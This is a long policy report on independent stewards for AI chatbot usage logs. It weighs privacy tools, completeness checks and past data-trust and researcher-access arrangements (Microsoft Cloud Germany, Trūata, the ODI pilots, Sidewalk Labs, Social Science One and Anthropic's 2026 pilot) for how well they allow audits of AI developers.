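A public log lists the approved programs, and anyone can compare them with the published source code. Outsiders can therefore check for themselves that Google added the promised noise.

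The system still depends on the chip maker not conspiring with Google. It also does not yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as how long a program takes or which parts of memory it uses. A later paper, *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026), addresses that weakness. An operator could also mix one real record with 99 fakes to pass a minimum of 100, which is one reason Cheu and colleagues rely on noise.

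The approved settings fix the amount of noise but not the question that the language model answers. This is enough to protect privacy but not for an audit, because a developer could replace "did the assistant encourage self-harm?" with a milder question. A steward would need the public log to fix the question and the model as well.

Secure hardware would help a steward mainly by proving that an AI developer had run the approved analysis. It would not hide chats from developers, because they already hold most of them in readable form.

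### Small groups and rare harms

The rules that protect small groups of users also hide harms that affect few people. If a study of 250,000 conversations drops groups of fewer than 50, a behaviour must occur in at least 1 in 5,000 conversations to appear, even if the software puts every case in the same group. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would produce only two or three cases. Anthropic also merges groups that are too small to publish, so those cases might end up in a larger group with a harmless title. It plans to raise the minimum, which would protect users better but hide more failures.

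More data would ease the conflict. The roughly 7,000 daily cases estimated earlier for ChatGPT would be far above any likely minimum, and noise with a standard deviation of 14 would barely change the count. But at the prices in the *Clio* paper, processing a full day of ChatGPT conversations would cost about $340,000, and someone would still have to read raw text to remove false alarms.

When Anthropic's safety team uses the tool to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and it can link results to accounts. A few authorised staff can then read flagged conversations. This is how Anthropic caught the spam network described earlier, so that case is not evidence that privacy-protected aggregates can reveal coordinated abuse.

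| Task | Are aggregates enough? | What else the steward needs |
|---|---|---|
| Following broad topics over time | Yes, if the questions and categories stay the same | A small raw sample to check the labels |
| Measuring a common, clearly defined behaviour | Usually | A raw sample to estimate the error rate |
| Measuring a known but rare failure | Only with a very large sample | Raw text to remove false alarms |
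| Finding a new, rare failure | No | Permission to search and read raw conversations |
| Finding coordinated accounts | No | Consistent pseudonyms, times and account details |
| Investigating an incident | No | The complete record, including tool use |

A steward could give most researchers aggregates and let a few investigators read raw records on its premises. It would need a written rule for when investigators may read them, such as after a serious complaint or a sudden rise in a harmful category. If investigators needed the developer's permission each time, the developer could stop an inquiry when it began to find something significant.

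### Checking that the data are complete

Noise and secure hardware cannot reveal whether a developer left records out. Anthropic disclosed the main exclusions from its three studies. It supplied no data from its Team, Enterprise or API customers, and the coding sample included only consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. Before release, its staff also removed or edited groups that covered 3% to 4.3% of the conversations in each study. Anthropic gave the researchers reasons for these changes, but the researchers could not check whether the list of exclusions was complete.

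There appears to be no published test of whether an AI developer's logs are complete. Besides searching the logs for donated chats, as suggested earlier, a steward could have its staff open ordinary accounts, chat with the model and later check whether those chats were in the data. These test chats could cover subjects that donors avoid, so even a handful about suicide would expose a developer that had removed every conversation on the subject. The steward would have to search the full records, because sampling or a minimum group size could remove its chats even if the developer had hidden nothing.

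To guard against later tampering, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs each day, a short code that changes if anyone alters or deletes a record. When the steward received the data, it could recalculate the code and compare it with the published one. Users have a right to delete their chats, so the developer would need to replace each deleted record with a marker giving the date and reason. The fingerprint would not reveal conversations that the developer never logged, but the test chats might.

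A few large business customers could also compare the number of requests they sent and paid for with the steward's totals. Secure hardware could then link the checks by proving that the approved program had processed every record covered by the published fingerprint.

A dishonest developer's best response would be to identify the test accounts and treat them differently. The steward would therefore have to pay for them as ordinary customers do, vary how its staff use them, and replace them regularly.

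## Trustees set up by or with the organisations that held the data

In four well-known cases, organisations that held data helped to design an independent body to look after it. *In trust, data* (Porcaro, 2021) cites all four while arguing that "data trust" has become a catch-all brand for arrangements with little in common. Microsoft gave a German company control over access to its customers' files. Mastercard and IBM founded a company to anonymise business data. The Open Data Institute (ODI) worked on designs for three projects, and Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a trust for a new district of Toronto. None of the four cases dealt with chatbot logs, but the founders had to decide how much control to give up, as an AI developer would.

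### Microsoft Cloud Germany

By 2015, many German businesses and public bodies were wary of storing data with American companies, because American authorities might demand it. Microsoft responded by keeping the data in Germany and letting another company decide who could see it. That November, Deutsche Telekom (2015) announced that its business-services arm, T-Systems, would act as "data trustee" for three Microsoft products, including the cloud platform Azure and Office 365. Microsoft opened the German version of Azure in September 2016, with data centres in Magdeburg and Frankfurt.

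T-Systems' powers came from contracts. Each customer signed an agreement with Microsoft and an amendment that made T-Systems the trustee. Microsoft could then see the customer's data only if T-Systems or the customer allowed it.

Microsoft's engineers had no standing right to open customers' mailboxes. If a customer's email failed and Microsoft had to examine the mailboxes, T-Systems would check the reason, give one engineer access to them for a limited time, and watch the engineer work. The access expired automatically, and the system kept a record where Microsoft could not reach it. T-Systems also had to approve and escort any Microsoft staff who visited the buildings. An outside authority approved the digital certificates that secured connections, so Microsoft could not issue itself one to get at the data. This description comes from a post by a Microsoft employee who helped to build the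 system.

T-Systems did not control the software, which Microsoft continued to write. According to Nextcloud's *Microsoft and Telekom no longer offer cloud storage under German jurisdiction*, a foreign government could perhaps have forced Microsoft to add a backdoor. T-Systems also had a commercial interest in the arrangement. Deutsche Telekom described the partnership as the next step in expanding its cloud business, and it planned to more than double its cloud revenue, then about €1 billion a year, by the end of 2018.

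The German cloud accepted new customers for less than two years. According to Microsoft's *Welcome to Azure Germany*, the company stopped accepting them and stopped adding features in August 2018. Existing customers could stay and still received security updates. In September 2020, Microsoft told them that the service would close on 29 October 2021 (Microsoft, 2020), and it has since confirmed the closure.

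In its 2018 announcement, Microsoft said that customers' needs had shifted and that the German cloud's isolation from its worldwide network limited the flexibility and consistency it could offer. It did not mention price. Meyer (2021), in *Germany’s ‘sovereign cloud’ is coming—and it’s provided by Google*, wrote that the German version cost more than ordinary Azure, received updates later and was reportedly harder to use.

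The harshest account is from *Handelsblatt*, a German business newspaper, as quoted by Nextcloud. It put the extra cost at 25% and described regular server failures, system updates that were often impossible, and delays and crashes when companies tried to connect to subsidiaries in Asia. Its sources said Microsoft had lost more than €100 million. Nextcloud sells a competing product and had an incentive to pick the worst passages, but the complaints about price and updates match Meyer's. Microsoft later advertised the replacement's "market competitive pricing".

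One IT practitioner, in the blog post *Azure Germany Learning*, also blames Microsoft for never investing enough in the German service to match the features of its main one. The practitioner argues that data protection was never the reason German companies stayed out of the cloud, since the German service solved that problem and still failed. This is one person's opinion, and a slow, expensive service is not a fair test of demand for independent control. Still, customers who wanted a trustee evidently did not want one enough to accept the service's drawbacks.

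Isolating the cloud helped make the trustee's control credible, but it also caused many of the problems, because a separate cloud needs its own maintenance and its customers cannot easily connect to systems elsewhere. As far as anyone has reported, the product did not sell, but its safeguards worked. None of these accounts contains any suggestion that T-Systems let Microsoft see data improperly or that Microsoft got round the controls.

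Microsoft then took back control of access. Cherry (2018), in *Microsoft to Control Future Data Centers in Germany*, reported that Deutsche Telekom would not be the trustee for the replacement data centres. But Microsoft gave it an "integral role" in bringing customers to the new service, and it also helped to move customers out of the old one. A trustee that hopes to keep working with its founder will find it hard to object when the founder abolishes the trustee's job.

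T-Systems tried again in 2021 with Google. Meyer reports that T-Systems was to manage customers' encryption and inspect Google's software updates before anyone installed them, which would have reduced the risk of a backdoor. The two companies also promised the same features and versions as Google's worldwide service, presumably in response to the earlier failure.

An AI developer could adopt the access controls almost unchanged. A steward could let auditors examine raw conversations in temporary, supervised sessions, and could keep the record of each session out of the developer's reach. But T-Systems existed to keep Microsoft away from customers' data, and had no mandate to study the data or admit researchers. A log steward would have the opposite task of giving outsiders access.

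Putting a log steward in the path of the live service would also be unwise, because every delay would affect users. If the steward worked from a copy of the logs, or ran queries alongside the service, a slow approval would delay a study but not a customer's conversation.

### Trūata

In March 2018, two months before the GDPR took effect, Mastercard and IBM announced Trūata, a Dublin-based company that would anonymise and analyse other companies' data. According to the launch announcement, in Finextra's *IBM and Mastercard combine to combat GDPR with Truata*, a "trust structure" would let the company operate independently of its beneficiaries and customers.

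Independence had a technical purpose. A company that removes names from its records but keeps the originals can often match the two sets and identify people again. Trūata's *No More Chalk vs Cheese* (2021), a paper produced with Mastercard, describes a way to keep them apart:

1. The client replaces names and other direct identifiers with codes and sends the coded records to Trūata.
2. Trūata replaces the client's codes with its own. Each side deletes its intermediate copy once it no longer needs it.
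3. Trūata assesses the remaining risk of re-identification, anonymises the records and trains a statistical model on them.
4. The client receives the model and runs it on the personal data that it may still lawfully use.

Anonymisation protected customers' privacy and also gave clients more freedom to use the data. Properly anonymised data fall outside the GDPR, so a company can analyse them for longer than it could keep the originals, and need not remove a person's record on request. For example, a bank could study ten years of spending even if it had to delete the underlying accounts after six.

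#### What the trust protected

Trūata (2019) described itself as "held via a trust structure". This wording suggests that trustees held the shares in an ordinary company, so that the trust property was the company rather than the data. That would avoid the dispute over whether data can be trust property, but the trust would then give nobody rights over the records.

The beneficiaries were businesses. The Irish Times' *Data analytics firm to hire 75 staff for Dublin HQ* reported that Trūata's "founding beneficiaries" had launched it as a trust, and that C3 IoT, an AI software company, had since joined as a beneficiary and technology supplier. It also reported that Ireland was chosen because its law was seen as less strict than other countries'. Cardholders do not appear among the beneficiaries. If they were not beneficiaries, a cardholder whose purchases Trūata analysed could complain under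 privacy law but could not sue the trustees for disloyalty.

The trust deed does not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot check who appointed the trustees or what limits the founders accepted. From the public descriptions, the deed seems to have protected Trūata's managers from the founders' instructions while letting the founders keep the financial benefit. It did not permanently prevent one founder from buying the whole company.

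Such a trust is easy to end under English and Irish law. Under a rule from the 1841 case *Saunders v Vautier*, adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to all the trust property can agree to end the trust and take the property. Two companies that are the only beneficiaries could therefore end it between themselves. It is not public whether Mastercard and IBM used this rule. The founders of a log steward could avoid the problem by choosing a charitable purpose, or by including future users among the beneficiaries, since people who have not yet signed up cannot consent to ending the trust.

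#### Customers, staff and money

Trūata hoped to sell to carmakers, airlines, insurers and banks, but Mastercard was one of its first customers as well as its founder. Trūata's *New analytics solution will empower Mastercard’s customers to drive business growth* (November 2020) announced a portal where Mastercard's European customers could analyse anonymised card payments. Much of Trūata's work therefore depended on Mastercard's data and commercial relationships.

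Its leadership also overlapped with Mastercard's. The first chief executive, Felix Marx, had been a Mastercard executive. The board included Mastercard's serving chief data officer, JoAnn Stonier, along with a computer scientist from University College Dublin and a data protection consultant. Martina Hund-Mejean joined in April 2019, the month after she retired as Mastercard's chief financial officer. A trust meant to be independent of a founder would have been more convincing with fewer people from that company, though their experience may have been useful to a young company and former employees can act independently.

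Taylor reported in *Mastercard Ireland profits decline after Truata writedown* that Mastercard's Irish subsidiary cut its valuation of Trūata from €11.3 million to €1.8 million in its 2020 accounts.

Mastercard took full ownership of Trūata in 2023. Mastercard's *Privacy-enhanced data collaboration* states that Trūata still operates as an independent entity, and in August 2026 Mastercard's *Powering innovation through responsible data use* called it an "independently operated subsidiary". Neither explains why Mastercard bought the rest. Judging by the write-down, IBM may no longer have wanted its share of a business that had disappointed.

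#### Is this capture?

In terms of ownership, Trūata shows the fourth route of capture in its simplest form. Mastercard holds the data that Trūata processes, is one of its customers, and now owns the whole company. A recruitment notice, Mastercard's *Truata Data Protection Officer, Privacy, AI & Data Responsibility*, places Trūata inside Mastercard's data and analytics division. The job includes aligning Trūata's privacy programme with Mastercard's business objectives as well as with regulation. Under the GDPR, an employer may not tell a data protection officer how to perform the role's legal tasks. The notice shows that Mastercard sets the goals, but it does not show that Mastercard has broken this rule.

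Trūata may still serve its original technical purpose. Mastercard's *Independent anonymisation* describes it as a separate EU company and a data controller in its own right. If its staff and computers are truly separate from Mastercard's, nobody at the parent company could easily match the anonymised records to the originals. There is no public evidence that anyone has matched them.

A body that audits AI usage logs would need more than separate computers, because it would have to publish findings that the developer disliked. Trūata never had to do this, because it gave its models and business insights to its clients, who could ignore any results they disliked. An AI developer that set up a similar company could truthfully say that the company protected users' privacy, while still controlling whether the public learned anything from users' conversations.

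### The Open Data Institute's three pilots

The British government took up data trusts as part of its industrial policy. In 2017, a review it had commissioned from Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti recommended data trusts to help organisations share data for AI. Porcaro notes that their proposal was closer to a standard for data-sharing contracts than to a trust in law. The government's Office for Artificial Intelligence and its innovation agency, Innovate UK, then supported the ODI in trying out the idea between late 2018 and spring 2019.

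The ODI worked with organisations that already held data or were in touch with those that did:

- **Wildlife trade.** With WILDLABS, a network for conservation technology, it explored how researchers and conservation groups could pool photographs and other records. Developers could use the photographs to train software that helps border officers recognise illegally traded animals and animal products.
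- **Food waste.** With WRAP, a British charity that works on waste, it considered how food manufacturers and retailers could share figures on what they throw away. Companies might not want competitors to see these figures.
- **Greenwich.** With the Greater London Authority and the Royal Borough of Greenwich, it looked at data from parking spaces for electric cars and from heating sensors in council housing.

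At a workshop in December 2018, Lawrence and other specialists started from the ODI's checklist for a data trust. A trust needed a clear purpose, a legal structure with trustees, some rights and duties over the data, a defined way of making decisions, a description of how people would share the benefits, and sustainable funding. The pilots could work out most of this on paper, but the government was paying for research and design, and nobody had promised to fund a steward for years afterwards.

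The pilots' lawyers doubted that data could be trust property, so they turned to contracts and companies instead. The ODI kept using "trust" more loosely to mean a legal structure that provides independent stewardship. This let the work continue, but it also meant a future "data trust" might owe its beneficiaries much less than they expected. Porcaro warns that such loose use wastes a real trust's value as a signal.

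Involve, a charity that promotes public participation, contributed to the review of governance. It favoured giving the people affected by a trust's decisions a part in designing and running it. This would matter most in Greenwich, where heating data could reveal when tenants were at home. London Economics, a consultancy, assessed the likely costs and benefits, but had no results to measure because no trust was operating.

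In the food-waste and Greenwich pilots, an existing organisation could probably have done much of a new steward's work under better contracts. WRAP already collected food-waste figures from companies under a voluntary agreement, and Greenwich already had authority over its council housing. The case for a new steward is stronger for chatbot logs, because no existing neutral body receives them from several developers.

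None of the three pilots appears to have led to an operating trust. In 2020, in a passage that Porcaro quotes, Hardinges wrote that data trusts would often add "a fairly significant degree of friction" to data sharing, and that the hard part was deciding where friction was warranted. That aim makes sense for protecting people, but it gives companies little reason to join. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental group, later paid the ODI and the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, to survey data trust projects, drawing on 45 practitioners and researchers. GPAI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* still called for work to turn excitement about the idea into "real-world progress".

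The pilots are weak evidence about whether a trust can resist pressure from a data holder, because nobody gave a trustee control of data that the holder wanted to keep, and no trustee published anything that a holder wanted to hide. The pilots are better evidence about how such projects stall. An AI developer could pay for a similar pilot and receive a thoughtful report without handing over any data. To prevent this, a pilot's funders could require the developer to commit specific logs and several years of running costs before the design work began.

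### Sidewalk Labs' urban data trust

In October 2017, Waterfront Toronto, the public agency redeveloping the city's lakeshore, chose Sidewalk Labs to help plan a district called Quayside. Sidewalk, which belonged to Google's parent company, Alphabet, wanted to use sensors throughout the district, for example to manage traffic and energy use. People soon asked who would control the data the sensors recorded.

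Sidewalk proposed an independent "civic data trust" in October 2018 and renamed it the "urban data trust" in its full plan, published in June 2019. It would have begun as a non-profit body rather than a trust in the legal sense.

The trust would have governed "urban data", meaning data collected in streets, parks and other shared places where people could not easily refuse. Any company that wanted to collect such data, including Sidewalk, would have had to explain to the trust what it would collect, why, and how it would protect privacy. This would have applied, for example, to counting pedestrians with a camera. The trust would have charged fees to cover its costs. By default, anyone could have used data that contained no personal information.

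Sidewalk left out data that people gave directly to a company, such as through an app or an account. The same rule would exclude most chatbot logs, since users type their messages into a service they have chosen. Sean McDonald, a data governance specialist who had written about civic trusts before Sidewalk's proposal, objected in 2018 that the plan left the most sensitive data outside the trust's protection.

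McDonald also objected that the proposal tied permission to collect data to permission to use them, when a trust ought to be able to grant one and refuse the other. Another objection was that the trust would have broad powers to audit but few ways to punish a company beyond restricting its access to data, which would matter little if most of the data were already public. McDonald questioned why the plan resisted a requirement to store the data in Canada. Some legal scholars and privacy advocates suspected that the trust's real purpose was to exempt data collected in the city from Canadian privacy law (Artyushina, 2021, *Privacy in a sustainable data economy*), though nobody has proved this.

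#### Who decided for the residents

Sidewalk, the company that wanted to install the sensors, had also written the rules for them. Sidewalk and Waterfront Toronto held public meetings, and the plan reserved one of the five seats on the trust's first board for a community representative. But critics argued that Torontonians were being asked to comment on a system whose main features Sidewalk had already chosen. Residents had not first decided whether they wanted the data collected at all. Many of the people the sensors would record could not have taken part, because they would only move to the district, or walk through it, years later.

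Privacy specialists had little more control. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as Sidewalk's adviser in October 2018. She had wanted every company to remove identifying details at the moment of collection. Sidewalk said it would do so itself but could not force others to. It said the trust would have to decide. The proposed trust had given Sidewalk a reason to postpone a promise that residents might have wanted from the start.

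Sidewalk also influenced the wider discussion of data trusts. It funded a primer on civic digital trusts that MaRS, a Toronto innovation centre, worked on with Waterfront Toronto, and Sidewalk's general counsel presented the project at the December 2018 workshop on data trusts. None of this was secret, and the primer explained trustees' duties of loyalty and prudence clearly enough. But Global Solutions Initiative's *Reclaiming data trusts* argues that well-financed interests that wanted to maximise data sharing were shaping public debate about trusts. An AI developer that paid for the main studies of log stewardship would have similar influence over the questions people asked.

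#### How far the trust contributed to the project's end

On 31 October 2019, before it abandoned the project, Sidewalk agreed with Waterfront Toronto to drop the proposed trust and leave data governance to Waterfront Toronto and existing law. The agreement also settled other disputes, including one over land. Sidewalk had planned for about 190 acres but was now limited to the original 12.

The project went on for another six months, until Sidewalk withdrew in May 2020. Its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, blamed the economic uncertainty of the Covid-19 pandemic and said the project was no longer financially viable without giving up core parts of the plan. A company has reason to prefer that explanation to admitting that the public had rejected its ideas, but the timing partly supports it, because the data trust was already gone by then.

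The trust probably contributed indirectly to Quayside's cancellation. The argument over data delayed Sidewalk and reduced its public support, and the October agreement made the project much smaller and so easier to abandon when the property market weakened. But the trust was at most one cause among several, and there is no good reason to think a better-designed trust would have saved Quayside.

### Who supplied the data, who paid and who could end it

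| | Microsoft Cloud Germany | Trūata | ODI pilots | Urban data trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Contracts | Company held through a trust, then a subsidiary | None adopted | Proposed non-profit body |
| Who supplied the data | Microsoft's business and public-sector customers | Mastercard and other business clients | Nobody; the planned sources were conservation groups, food companies and public bodies | Nobody; the planned sources were organisations with sensors in the district |
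| Who paid | Customers, with Microsoft reportedly covering large losses | Its founders and clients | The British government, for research and design | Sidewalk paid for much of the planning; fees would have paid for the trust |
| Steward's main power | To refuse Microsoft access | To process clients' data separately | None | To approve or refuse collection and use |
| Who could end it | Microsoft | Its founders, probably by agreement | The funder or the data holders | Sidewalk and Waterfront Toronto |
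| Outcome | Closed in October 2021 | Fully owned by Mastercard since 2023 | No operating trust | Dropped in October 2019 |
| Likely main cause | High price and isolation from the main service | Weak business and no lasting barrier to a takeover | No commitment of data or long-term money | Public distrust of a plan written by the company it would regulate |

The customers of Microsoft Cloud Germany came closest to having a say, because they had chosen to use a trustee and could take their data elsewhere, but they could not keep the service open. In the other three cases, the people the data described could not start the arrangement or stop it from ending.

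Both stewards that operated depended on selling a service, which made them vulnerable even if nobody interfered with their work. A log steward would be more vulnerable, because its most useful findings might be ones that no developer would pay for. Funding from several developers would help only if none could withdraw its share early.

Microsoft's customers had more than three years between the end of new sales and the closure, which was enough time to move their data. A log steward would need similar notice from a developer, and the right to keep the records it had already received, or at least to finish studying them. Without those terms, a developer could end the contract to stop the steward from answering an awkward question.

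## Access by the company's permission: Facebook in 2018 and AI developers in 2026

A company can also keep its data and let chosen researchers study them, under contracts that leave the researchers free to publish what they find. Facebook did this in 2018 and 2020. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders study some of their own logs on similar terms.

### A commission between Facebook and researchers

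In the spring of 2018, Facebook was facing harsh criticism over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had bought data on millions of Facebook users from an academic. Within days of the scandal, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford were working with Facebook on a way for researchers to study the platform's effect on elections. They launched Social Science One for this purpose that July.

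King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, write that a company may show everything to a consultant who agrees not to publish without permission, but shows little to outside academics, who can publish what they like. Social Science One split full access and the freedom to publish between two groups. A commission of senior academics would see whatever it needed inside Facebook, sign confidentiality agreements and give up the right to publish from what it saw. It would then choose outside academics to receive particular datasets and publish without Facebook's approval.

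If Facebook were fighting a secret lawsuit over political advertising, the commission would know about it and could turn down a project on that subject without saying why. This protected the company's secrets, but rejected applicants had to trust the commission's judgement.

Eight foundations with differing politics pooled money to pay the researchers. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American nonprofit, handled the grants and organised reviews of the proposals. Facebook paid only its own costs, such as preparing the data. According to Social Science One's *Facebook Project FAQ*, Facebook could reject only proposals or publications that broke the law or endangered users' privacy. If Facebook withheld relevant data, the commission had to say so publicly.

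Facebook still had considerable influence over what was studied. It appointed the first co-chairs jointly with the foundations, and it had to agree to the general topic. Facebook described the research as "entirely prospective", which excluded the 2016 US election, the source of much of the public concern. King and Persily's general model would also let a company step in if a project compromised its proprietary information or competitive position, a much wider exception than the two in the FAQ.

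### Twenty months of delay

The first dataset was supposed to show how web links spread on Facebook and what kinds of people saw them. King and Persily expected it to take about two months, but it took twenty.

About six months after the launch, Social Science One announced that Facebook could not yet deliver the promised data. Researchers would start with a "URLs-light" version, which described the links but not who had seen them, and with two existing Facebook tools for tracking popular posts and political advertisements. Social Science One mentioned the duty to report a broken promise, but concluded that Facebook had not broken one. The company was building better privacy systems, which was taking longer than expected.

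Much of the delay came from a disagreement about the law. Facebook sometimes argued that the GDPR and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission prevented researchers from analysing data on individuals, even without names. King and Persily, in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, disagreed, but they acknowledged that Facebook would bear the consequences if they were wrong. Facebook had already had to pay a $5 billion fine. The academic commission's duty to report was a weak defence against this kind of delay, because a company that is stalling can give the same explanation as one that is being careful.

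In 2019 the foundations funding the project wrote to the SSRC that 83 scholars had received only part of the promised data, and that some could not complete their research. They recommended winding the project down unless Facebook delivered the full dataset by 30 September. Facebook released another dataset in September, but not the promised one. The Hewlett Foundation (2019) then announced that the funders would not extend their support and that the original project would end that year. The SSRC had already promised to pay existing researchers in full.

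Social Science One and Facebook responded that the foundations had planned to fund the project for only a year, and that more than 60 researchers already had data. But in December 2019, Social Science One's European Advisory Committee called the situation "untenable" and said the light dataset had extremely limited scientific value. King and Persily also signed the statement.

One of the funders, the Omidyar Network, had made its $1.35 million conditional on progress and never paid it. *Lessons learned and our continued pledge* (Drinkwater, 2020), written for the funder, said the project "did not succeed", mainly because Facebook had not delivered the data on time. It also blamed the funders for setting up the project's governance in haste. Withholding the money was unlikely to put much pressure on Facebook, because the foundations were paying the academics. A steward's funders can enforce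 a deadline on a developer only if the developer loses money by missing it.

### The dataset and its missing users

Facebook finally delivered the dataset in early 2020. It covered 38 million links, each shared publicly more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. Messing's team at Facebook built the dataset, which broke down views and reactions by month, country, age and gender, and in the United States also by political leaning (Messing 2020, *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release*).

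Facebook added noise to the figures under a form of differential privacy that protected single actions, such as one click. King and Persily said that for most purposes using the noisy data was like using a large sample instead of all the data, though the noise made some questions about small groups impossible to answer. Ordinary statistical methods can give biased answers when the data are noisy, so King and colleagues had to develop new methods.

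The 100-share minimum also caused the dataset to overrepresent fake news. People who saw fake news were more likely to share it publicly than people who saw other links, so more of it passed the minimum. Allen, Mobius and colleagues compared the dataset with figures from Nielsen, a company that measures audiences, and reported corrected results in a 2022 addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. In December 2018, fake news accounted for 2.5% of clicks from Facebook in Nielsen's data but 10% in the original Facebook dataset.

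Minimum group sizes could distort AI usage data in the same way. If people ask about a conspiracy theory in nearly identical words but describe their illnesses in many different ways, a minimum would remove more of the medical conversations and make the conspiracy theory look more common than it was.

In September 2021, Facebook admitted a more basic error. Alba (2021), in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, reported that the American data covered only about half of Facebook's US users, because the company had accidentally left out everyone whose political leaning it could not detect. King said that dozens of papers had used the data, according to a *Washington Post* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

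When Facebook supplied the missing users' data, the measured share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. The error had made the company look worse than it should have, which suggests an honest mistake. Allen and colleagues found that their main result still held after the correction.

The error had gone unnoticed for about nineteen months. *The Independent* credits Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino with discovering it, and according to Engadget, a transparency report that Facebook published in August 2021 brought it to light. Giglietto had been a member of the European committee that called in 2019 for independent auditors to check whether platforms' data were complete. The commission had broad rights to ask questions inside Facebook, but evidently nobody had used them to check that no users were missing from the data. A steward for AI logs would need to check every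 delivery this way.

Social Science One still exists, now as a consortium of research centres. An endowment pays for its core operations, but the consortium still needs companies to agree to share their data.

### Independence by permission

In 2020, academics with links to Social Science One began a closer partnership with Facebook to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. In some experiments, users who had agreed to take part left the platforms for a time or saw posts in chronological rather than algorithmic order. Facebook (2020) promised that the researchers would register their hypotheses in advance and publish their results openly. It also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the project and comment on it publicly.

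Wagner sat through about 350 online meetings. When *Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023, he wrote in *Science* that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but that the partnership was not a model for others. He called it "independence by permission", which he said "is not independent at all", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*

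Wagner explained the phrase in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023). Meta, Facebook's parent company, paid for the study. The outside academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the research design, interpretation and framing of the papers. But they declined to become temporary Meta employees, so they could not handle the raw data. They checked code and sometimes watched over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran an analysis. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the academics invent and test new features.

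The academics also depended on Meta to tell them what data existed. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team wanted data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Researchers who study AI logs could have the same problem. For example, they will not ask for the risk flags a developer attaches to chats if they do not know the flags exist.

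Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers suggested finishing the experiments first, and they told Wagner that these were the least likely to find large effects. This order was practical because experiments are quicker to analyse, but the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for political polarisation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to research showing little evidence that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Both *Science* and Wagner thought he had gone too far. The academics had persuaded Meta to hold back Clegg's statement until the papers were nearly out, but they could not control its content.

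Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, later noted that Facebook had made significant changes to its algorithm during the study. These may have reduced the amount of polarising content, and the researchers who ran the study accept that they could have affected the results. An AI developer might also change a model's standing instructions or safety filters during a study, so a steward would need a dated list of product changes along with the logs.

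### How Anthropic's pilot worked

Anthropic began working with three outside groups in February 2026: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. According to Anthropic, it chose them because they had expertise that it lacked and because it already knew and trusted them. Each study went through five stages:

1. The researchers proposed a study and wrote the questions they wanted Anthropic Insights, the company's tool for grouping conversations, to answer. Anthropic's staff helped with the technical wording.
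2. Anthropic tried the questions on WildChat, and the researchers could then revise them one last time.
3. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final questions, and the company ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.
4. Its staff read every group description, and edited or removed some before sending the results to the researchers.
5. The researchers had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first draft with Anthropic.

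The researchers never saw a Claude user's conversation or ran a query themselves. Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude.ai chatbot, while METR studied Claude Code, a programming tool. Anthropic left out its business customers, so METR's study of programmers' productivity missed people who used Claude Code through an employer's account. Anthropic chose a period for METR that included a new model's release, so that METR could compare use before and after.

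The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Otherwise it had no say over the findings, and the researchers could publish results that embarrassed it. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the drafts described its tool, but says the conclusions are entirely the researchers' own.

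It also reported how much it had edited or removed from the answers to open-ended questions:

| Study | Share of groups edited or removed | Share of conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures exclude the one question whose answers Anthropic withheld completely. In all three studies, the affected groups were larger than average, and in Stanford's they were more than twice the average size. Anthropic shared most of the groups that described misuse and withheld only details of how users had got around its safeguards. This rule is sensible because publishing a method that works would help other people use it. But an auditor would want to know how often the safeguards failed, which a reader cannot work out if whole groups are missing. Anthropic could publish a total for each study without describing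 the methods.

### What the three teams found

In more than half of the conversations the Stanford team studied, people gave Claude work that affected others or was hard to undo, often by asking for legal or financial guidance. Earlier research suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. The team also found that friction was common but often useful, because it made people clarify what they wanted.

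In Oxford's early results, people were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. This does not establish which came first, since a friendly user may also get warmer replies. Patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment closely resembled those in a separate study of internet browsing.

METR's preliminary finding that newer models save programmers more time relies on Claude's guesses about how long each task would have taken without AI. METR compared such guesses with known times from an earlier study of software developers and found that the two were correlated. They could be correlated even if Claude's guesses were all twice as long as they should be, which would exaggerate the time saved. But this error would affect every model equally, so the newer models would still show greater time savings.

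When Anthropic announced these results in August 2026, only the Stanford team had completed its write-up. None of the three studies was designed to check Anthropic's claims about its own safety. The pilot therefore provides little evidence of how the company would respond to a seriously damaging finding.

### Why the pilot was slow and costly

Anthropic says the pilot took a lot of resources and describes the time from the first partnerships to published data, about six months, as slow for an AI lab. Computing was probably a small part of the expense, since processing 250,000 conversations would cost about $120 at the price in the 2024 *Clio* paper. Staff time must have cost far more, because people had to help design each study, check it for legal and privacy problems and read all the results.

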